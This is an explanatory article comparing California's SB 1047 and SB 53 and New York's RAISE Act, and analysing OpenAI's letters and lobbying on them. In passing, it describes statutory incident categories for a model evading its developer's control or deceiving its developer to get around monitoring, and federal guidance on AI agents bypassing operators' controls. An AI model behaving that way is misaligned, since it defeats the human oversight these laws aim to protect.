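# OpenAI's positions on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

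## What are SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the first two US state laws on the safety of the most capable AI models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, took public positions on all three bills.

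All three bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because there is no agreed measure of capability, the drafters relied on the computing power used in training, and all three bills set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above that threshold in October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major laboratories to cross it soon.

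The bills differ in what they require of the developers they cover. SB 1047 would have regulated how developers test a model, whether they can shut it down, whether they take reasonable care, and whether they may release it. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The RAISE Act was initially closer to SB 1047, but its final version is closer to SB 53.

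### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. Its sponsors, which in California are outside groups that back a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later, by 29 votes to 9 according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from his office.

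The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also applied to companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill set no revenue threshold for developers.

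SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control, and write a safety and security protocol detailed enough for a third party to check whether the company had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", a category that included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one.

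That last prohibition was the core of the bill. A court would ultimately have decided whether a risk was unreasonable or a developer's care reasonable, and could have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies with comparably powerful models. To support the prohibition, the bill would also have required developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026, provide an annual compliance statement signed by a senior executive, and report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

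The attorney general would have enforced these requirements and could have sought damages and court orders as well as penalties. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those caps would have been about $10 million and $30 million. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve regulations updating the thresholds.

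### The veto and the expert group

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a company used a system, so strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, so long as it rested on evidence.

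In his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the suggestion that his bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He complained that the governor's office had not shared its criticisms while there was still time to amend the text. He also said he looked forward to working with the governor's group of AI experts in the next session.

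That group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, supplied much of the reasoning for the next bill. Its leading members were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. In 2025 it published a report that favoured transparency and a policy of "trust but verify", as its leaders put it in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). (Singer was a lead writer of the report, so the Carnegie commentary comes from someone close to the law's origins.)

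### SB 53

Wiener also wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning towards the total, but drops the cost test. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer" with some duties. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

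The compute threshold was probably not the main reason Newsom vetoed SB 1047, since he signed SB 53 with the same threshold twelve months later. SB 53 does direct the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the two bills differ more in what they require of developers whose models exceed the threshold.

The chief duty of a large frontier developer is to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its models. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,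 carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

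SB 53 doesn't specify how strict a framework must be, so a company could comply by setting itself modest standards on each of the ten topics. But breaking those standards violates state law, and the state can enforce them, so SB 53 goes somewhat further than disclosure. It doesn't include SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care, though the Legislature observes in its findings that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". An earlier draft also required third-party audits for some systems, but legislators removed that requirement, and a framework need only describe the developer's approach to outside assessment.

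Frontier developers must publish a transparency report each time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

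A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe the reporting duty as one for large developers, but the statute places it on every frontier developer. They are right that the bar is high. The definition has four branches:

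- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its outputs), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

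So the theft of a model's weights is not on its own a reportable incident if no one is injured. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would have protected all of a developer's employees and contractors. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows in court that a protected disclosure contributed to a reprisal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence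 that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for a larger company. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have reporting duties but face no fine for violating them.

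### The RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Both houses passed it on 12 June 2025 (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*), but it reached Governor Hochul only in December. She signed it on condition of agreed changes, including the removal of a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* had described this ban in the June text. New York makes such changes through a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that carries out what the governor and legislature agreed at signing. Hochul signed this one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

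The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats SB 53's definitions almost word for word, including the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million and the four types of critical safety incident. It also lists the same ten topics for the safety framework, but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each one.

The RAISE Act differs from SB 53 mostly in how it is administered and enforced. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that period can begin as soon as it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with that office every two years, name their major owners and pay a share of its costs. The office may write further rules,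 including additional reporting requirements, while SB 53 gives no Californian agency that power. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The duties begin on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (California, as passed) | SB 53 (California, as signed) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
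|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative sponsor | Wiener | Wiener | Bores and Gounardes |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training cost; some fine-tuned versions | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Shutdown capability, testing, reasonable care, no release at unreasonable risk, yearly audit | Published safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the office's costs |
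| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks | None |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements |
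| Maximum main penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Fate | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Passed June 2025; signed 19 December 2025; amended March 2026 |

### Europe, Washington and the patchwork argument

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or EU code of practice, is a voluntary document from July 2025. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI.

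The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Until 2025 it was the US AI Safety Institute. SB 1047 would have directed developers to consider the institute's guidance, and Newsom's veto message cited its work on national security risks as an example of evidence-based policy.

Both laws matter here because of deemed compliance, also called a safe harbour, which treats a company as having met one law because it has met, or signed up to, another. SB 53 allows this only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it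 breaks Californian law if it fails to meet that standard. SB 53's requirements on the framework, transparency reports and whistleblowers still apply. The RAISE Act has the same mechanism, but developers who use it must send copies of their federal reports to the New York office.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. SB 53 itself overrides any rule on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later, while Congress was still struggling to agree on federal standards, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

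The usual argument for preemption is that if each state writes its own AI law, developers face a patchwork of different duties, so a single federal law would be better. Pozza, Scott and White, in an article on the RAISE Act, describe the Trump administration as seeking federal legislation for this reason. Hochul replied that New York had built on California's framework to create "a unified benchmark", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026).

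She has a fair point about these two states, since a company can write one framework and publish it for both. It still has to meet two reporting deadlines and make a separate filing in New York, where the new office can add requirements later. The argument is stronger as a prediction about other states. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins noted a Republican-sponsored bill in Michigan that had similar transparency rules and also included the third-party audits California had dropped.

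## Why did OpenAI oppose SB 1047?

OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, made this argument in a letter to Senator Wiener dated 21 August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). He said very little about what the bill would have required of developers, and most of his argument would have applied equally to a milder state law.

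OpenAI sent its letter late, when only the Assembly floor vote and the Senate's vote on the Assembly's changes remained. Wiener had introduced the bill on 7 February, the Senate had passed it on 21 May, and it had cleared its last Assembly committee on 15 August, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024). By then, OpenAI had been able to raise objections for months. It hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, KQED reported, and Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for engaging with the company over several months.

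Legislators had also just softened the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the last two sets of amendments to 19 and 22 August, before and after the letter. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the 19 August text dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, and no longer required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Another change, which came from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, limited the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

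Kwon mentioned none of these changes. One of the sources he quoted, a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, is dated 7 August, before legislators made them.

A week after Kwon's letter, the Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Kwon had also sent the letter to Newsom, who vetoed the bill for reasons other than OpenAI's main objection.

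### The argument in the letter

Kwon did not number his points, but the argument has five premises:

1. Some of the harms the bill addressed, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are matters of national security, which the federal government manages best.
2. The relevant experts are scarce, and the federal agencies have the knowledge and resources. If states compete for the same people, they will weaken the federal effort and fragment policy.
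3. A single federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China and lead on global standards. A patchwork of state laws would not.
4. SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.
5. The White House and Congress were already addressing the risks.

He concluded that Washington should regulate frontier models, as it primarily regulates the telephone and the internet.

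The fifth premise matters most. The other four, if true, show that a federal law would be better than a Californian one, and Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter. But California's legislators were choosing between a state law and whatever the federal government would do without one, so Kwon's case depended on the federal government doing enough.

He wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's goal of ensuring that companies develop and deploy frontier models safely, and he accepted that states have a role in AI policy. The areas he left to them were bias in hiring, deepfakes, and infrastructure such as data centres and power plants. Infrastructure is an odd inclusion because it is help that AI companies want from states, not a restriction on them.

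OpenAI's lobbying that year also fits poorly with what Kwon wrote about hiring. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had a bill to outlaw discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance, health care and other sectors, but she withdrew it after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment. KQED listed OpenAI among the tech companies that had lobbied against the bill. OpenAI could have opposed the broad version while favouring a narrower law on hiring without contradicting itself, but Kwon named no state bill that the company supported.

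### Did Kwon criticise any provision?

Wiener replied the same day in a press release, which Longterm Wiki copied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. His most quoted line was that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill".

Kwon named three parts of the bill: the safety and security protocols, the attorney general's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models. He objected to a state running them, not to what they would have done. He did not mention the shutdown capability, the yearly audits, the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, or the whistleblower protections.

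Wiener took OpenAI's silence on the bill's core provisions to mean that the company appeared to accept them as "reasonable and implementable". That doesn't follow, because a company that thinks a state shouldn't legislate on a subject has little reason to propose better wording, even if it dislikes the existing text.

He also said the bill asked large laboratories to do what they had already promised, which was to test their models for catastrophic risk. OpenAI had made such promises, and Kwon wrote that the White House commitments of 2023 reinforced the company's existing practices. But a promise to test is much weaker than a legal duty of care that a court can enforce with penalties tied to the cost of training. A company could in good faith accept the testing and object to the liability. Kwon did not make this argument, though it would have been a serious one against SB 1047.

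### National security and scarce experts

On national security, Wiener answered that a requirement to test for catastrophic capabilities could only help. He cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* quotes Weber, who welcomed the bill's security requirements because he feared that adversaries might steal a powerful system from a leading laboratory. These endorsements show that people with a security background disagreed with Kwon about the bill, but they aren't evidence against his claim about where the expertise is.

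Kwon's claim had some merit. To judge whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon, an evaluator may need secret information that federal staff can see and state staff usually can't. Representative Josh Gottheimer made a similar point about private testing organisations in November 2026, arguing that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

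But SB 1047 left the testing to developers and the checking to private auditors, rather than asking Californian officials to evaluate models. This would not have stopped federal agencies from running their own tests.

The worry about competition for talent applied better to the July version of the bill, which would have created a Frontier Model Division. By the time Kwon wrote, the state would mainly have needed lawyers in the attorney general's office and members for the Board of Frontier Models. The yearly audits might have drawn on the same small pool of experts, but he didn't mention them.

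### The patchwork

Kwon gave no example of conflicting state laws, and could hardly have, since SB 1047 would have been the first of its kind. He was worried about what would happen if other states followed with different rules. That was a reasonable concern, but it's a weaker objection to the first such law than to a later one.

The usual reply, which two former OpenAI employees made in a letter discussed below, is that Congress could preempt California's law if it ever passed meaningful AI regulation. A defender of Kwon might answer that preemption takes political agreement, and that developers would have to live with the state rules until Congress reached it. This is true, but the federal framework Kwon wanted would need the same agreement. The patchwork of state laws would be short-lived if Congress acted soon, and if it could last for years because Congress was unlikely to act, Kwon's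 framework would be unlikely too.

His comparison with the internet has a similar weakness, since California passed its own data privacy law because Congress had not acted. Wiener used that law as his main example of a state filling a gap. He argued that it would never have passed if legislators had waited for Congress, and wrote that without it Californians would have had no protection for their data.

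Kwon also wrote that frontier regulation is connected to open-source models, investment rules and export controls, and that federal authorities are best placed to manage the trade-offs among them. Few would dispute that federal authorities are best placed to handle export controls, but SB 1047 did not regulate exports.

### Leaving California

As evidence that companies would leave, Kwon cited Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who had warned of a real risk that they would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

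Wiener called the claim that companies would leave California a tired argument. SB 1047 would have covered any company doing business in the state, so a developer could not have escaped it by moving its headquarters. He added that the tech industry had also predicted companies would leave over the data privacy law, and that this never happened.

His reply answers the threat to incorporate elsewhere, but not Lofgren's other possibility, that developers might keep a model out of California. That would have let them avoid at least the rules on release, though they would have lost customers in the country's most populous state. The reply also doesn't fully answer Kwon's version of the argument, which was about people. If the bill had made California a worse place to build AI, some engineers and founders might have left, regardless of where the law applied. But a founder who moved to Texas would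 have faced the same duties if they trained a model costing more than $100 million and sold access to it in California.

The Digital Insider, citing unnamed sources, wrote that OpenAI had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices because of regulatory uncertainty. This is the one report that OpenAI acted on its concern, and it is weak evidence. Even if it's accurate, a company loses little by pausing during a legislative fight, and the pause helps its argument.

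Kwon's letter cited Californian Democrats in Congress who had made similar points. The previous week, eight of them had urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", Fortune (2024) reported. The bill's sponsor was also a Californian Democrat.

### The former employees' letter

Two days after Kwon's letter, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) urged Newsom and the leaders of both houses to pass the bill. William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo on its policy staff. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly. They were "disappointed but not surprised" that it had lobbied against SB 1047.

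They wrote that the federal measures Kwon cited did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They argued that Congress had made clear it would not pass meaningful AI regulation, and that OpenAI had also threatened to leave the EU over its AI Act but had stayed. Most of SB 1047's requirements matched commitments OpenAI had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, but the bill would have made developers show the public that they were keeping them. Their account was more exact than Wiener's because it acknowledged that the bill added this accountability.

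They also argued from experience, alleging in their letter that OpenAI had made departing staff sign away the right to criticise it or risk losing vested equity worth millions of dollars, had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. Both had fallen out with the company. Their allegations bear less on Kwon's arguments than on whether the public should rely on voluntary commitments, the alternative he was offering.

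The bill's biggest change for people like them would have been its whistleblower protections. Existing law mainly protected employees who reported violations of state law, as The Markup (2024) explained. SB 1047 would also have protected those who reported a model capable of causing critical harm, even if no one had broken a law. Asked about Kokotajlo's earlier comments, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Markup that company policy protects employees' right to raise issues.

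Saunders and Kokotajlo concluded that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith. They contrasted the company with Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, asked for amendments and then judged the bill likely to do more good than harm. The contrast is fair and is the best evidence they had, but it doesn't show bad faith. Kwon held that no state should regulate these risks, and someone who sincerely believes that won't spend much time on amendments.

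In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and referred reporters to Kwon's letter, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024). The statement did not identify the mischaracterization.

Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that in September around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill.

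### What became of the federal measures

Kwon wrote that members of Congress had introduced bills to regulate frontier models, citing as an example the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), which OpenAI had endorsed. But that bill would have given the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law and had it write voluntary standards and guidelines, according to Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024). Of the two other bills he named, one concerned researchers' access to computing and data, and the other concerned AI education. None of the three would have required developers to test models before releasing them.

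S. 4178 was also unlikely to pass. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Congress had mostly given up on AI legislation until after the election. A week before Kwon's letter, the law firm Mintz wrote that the Senate had too little time left before the election for any of the committee's AI bills. The Senate placed S. 4178 on its calendar on 18 December 2024, the last action recorded in FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

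President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was a firmer example, because it directed the Commerce Department to collect safety-test results from developers of the most powerful models. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had "signed on" to the order and that it contained voluntary commitments. But companies don't sign executive orders, and OpenAI had made those commitments to the White House three months earlier, as Kwon had correctly written a page before. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

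OpenAI could have foreseen this. According to DLA Piper, when the Senate committee approved S. 4178, its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, said he expected Trump to revoke the order if he won, and Cruz tried to strike the AI Safety Institute from the bill. So in August 2024, two of the federal measures Kwon relied on depended heavily on an election less than three months away.

The institute survived as CAISI, but in poor shape. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the government had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. By then OpenAI was asking policymakers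 to give the center more money and support. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the center in law. A Senate committee had advanced S. 4178 nearly two years earlier.

The federal government still has expertise in this area. In October 2026 the centre joined the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in issuing ten practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Kwon said federal agencies do this kind of work best. But the practices are voluntary, including notifying the government, which SB 1047 would have required at state level. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI security also relies on voluntary testing and expressly rules out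 mandatory licensing, MeriTalk reported.

Rules for frontier developers were still only proposals in Congress in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some resemble SB 1047. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down any covered system whose training cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

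## What did OpenAI ask Governor Newsom for in August 2025?

OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's frontier model rules once it had signed either the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a letter dated 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) presented this as a way for California to lead on AI policy by aligning its rules with those of other democracies.

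### What would have counted as compliance

Under Lehane's proposal, a developer could qualify if it chose to "sign onto" a parallel regulatory framework, such as the EU code, or "enter into" a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant federal agency. Either was enough, so a developer that had signed the code could qualify without letting an American agency test its models.

In both cases, a developer only had to sign. Lehane did not ask California to check whether the developer had followed the code or fixed the problems that federal testers found, and he did not say what should happen if it later broke the code or withdrew from its agreement. The federal option was especially loose because, although he mentioned CAISI several times, his request covered any "safety-oriented" agreement with any relevant agency.

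Lehane was writing a letter, not a draft bill, and may have assumed that signatories would keep their promises. He wrote that his approach would let the state ensure that companies "adhere to global and federal safety ecosystems". He also made a milder recommendation, to build the provisions of the code and the CAISI agreements into "any compliance pathway". A regulator could have followed that advice by accepting a document written for Brussels as evidence on a particular point. But his specific request would have required companies only to sign.

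Press summaries made the request sound more modest than it was. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) described signatories as "presumptively compliant", which would still let the state show that a company had fallen short. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* was more critical, but it also described an exemption for companies that complied with looser guidelines elsewhere, whereas Lehane had not asked that companies prove they complied.

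He never named SB 53, referring only to "state requirements" and to requirements that California was contemplating. There is little doubt that he meant SB 53, since it was the state's successor to SB 1047 and most of the letter is about frontier model safety. But omitting the name made the request broader, so that read literally it would have covered whatever California required of frontier developers, including whistleblower protections. It also meant that the letter didn't put OpenAI on record for or against the bill.

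Lehane separately asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could better afford. Together, the two exemptions would have left very few companies subject to California's requirements. By early September, according to Transformer, most frontier companies except Meta had signed the EU code. Meta would have been the main company still covered, and only until it reached an agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to CAISI evaluations, so it would probably have qualified for an exemption immediately.

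### Lehane's reasons

Lehane first argued that California would be duplicating the EU code, which he wrote already created requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California". A company that has written a safety document for one regulator can reasonably object to writing a second on the same subject for another. But Lehane asked for an exemption from all of the requirements California was contemplating, and the overlap he described would justify exempting developers only from the duplicated ones.

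He then argued that a state "simply cannot" match the capacity for safety reviews under CAISI and the EU code, including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. Kwon had made a similar argument against SB 1047. It is no stronger against SB 53, since neither bill asked state officials to test models. The version of SB 53 then before the Assembly would have required independent audits, but only from 2030.

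The argument also supports the federal agreement much better than it supports Lehane's other option, the EU code. The code itself cannot test anything, and there is no obvious reason the European officials who oversee it would have access to American secrets. If classified testing is what makes state rules unnecessary, California should have insisted on the federal agreement, but Lehane would have let developers choose the code instead.

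A better version of this argument is that companies will be more willing to work with federal testers if they get something in return. Lehane wrote that states "genuinely interested in safety" should encourage such partnerships. An exemption could have encouraged a company without a federal agreement to sign one, but it could not have had that effect on OpenAI, which already had one, or on companies that qualified through the EU code.

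Lehane worried that a liability regime might push small developers out of California and that compliance costs would burden them more than they would large companies. The liability concern fitted SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to damages for catastrophic harm, but SB 53 was mainly about transparency. When he wrote, SB 53's heavier duties already applied only to companies with annual revenue above $100 million.

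He warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA, a 1970 law, requires public agencies to review a project's environmental effects before approving it. In a blog post the next day, OpenAI (2025) said that CEQA had made housing much harder to build because people had not understood the law's broader effects.

The comparison with CEQA is fair as a general warning that laws have unforeseen drawbacks, but it is a weak comparison for SB 53. CEQA delays construction because projects must be reviewed before they can be approved, while SB 53 required no approval before a company trained or released a model. SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk would have been a closer match.

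Lehane's last argument was that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain if inconsistent standards burdened their US competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace and technology industries. The argument depends on how heavy the burden is, but he gave no estimate of what SB 53 would cost a company like OpenAI. It is also no reason to accept a developer's signature instead of proof that the developer had met the European or federal standard, since accepting proof would have reduced inconsistency just as well.

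Lehane ended by saying that if California took up his proposal, OpenAI "would be excited to consider being the first" to sign a "California Approach" that reinforced the European and federal standards. He did not describe what this would contain or commit OpenAI to signing it. Companies sign voluntary codes but are bound by statutes whether they sign or not, so he seems to have imagined the state's contribution as something closer to the EU code than to SB 53.

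### How the blog post differed

OpenAI published a post about the letter on 12 August. The post repeated the request but reversed the two options, putting an agreement with a federal agency "like CAISI" before the EU code. The new order makes no legal difference, but it fits the rest of the post, which focused much more on Washington than the letter did.

OpenAI's later post opened with a choice between clear national standards and a patchwork of state rules, drawn from the roughly 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures. Lehane's letter doesn't contain the word "patchwork". Lehane had wanted to align California with standards that "leading democracies, including the US and EU" were adopting, while the post referred to standards adopted by the US government and described global standards as emerging "by virtue of US leadership". The post left out the "California Approach" and the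 claim that states lacked the capacity for advanced testing.

The two texts most likely differ because they had different readers. A Democratic governor with ambitions to lead on technology policy might like a Californian model that draws on Europe, while the Trump administration and Republicans in Congress would not. Both texts share the idea of California "creating a national model" for other states. OpenAI developed this idea in a later post, arguing that states could build a de facto national standard step by step.

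The letter and the post also differ on whether OpenAI had signed the EU code. Lehane wrote that the company had announced the previous week that it intended to sign, although he later counted it among the first to have signed such frameworks. According to the post, OpenAI had already signed. The difference matters because, under OpenAI's proposal, signing would have exempted a company from California's rules.

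### The March proposal to the White House

OpenAI had proposed exchanging voluntary cooperation for relief from state law five months earlier. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for suggestions for an AI Action Plan, and OpenAI replied on 13 March. In that submission, Lehane (2025) put preemption first among his proposals.

Lehane proposed a federal programme, overseen by the Commerce Department and perhaps built out of the US AI Safety Institute, that would be a single "front door" for AI companies. Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would learn about their models' risks and capabilities, including by testing the models on secure federal premises. In return, companies would receive tools, classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability.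 That protection would include preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane's example was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed nearly six months earlier.

In an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane said part of the incentive to work with the government should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse than federal oversight.

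The August request had the same structure but did not depend on Congress. A footnote to the submission acknowledged that preemption would need an act of Congress, whereas Lehane asked California to grant the exemption itself.

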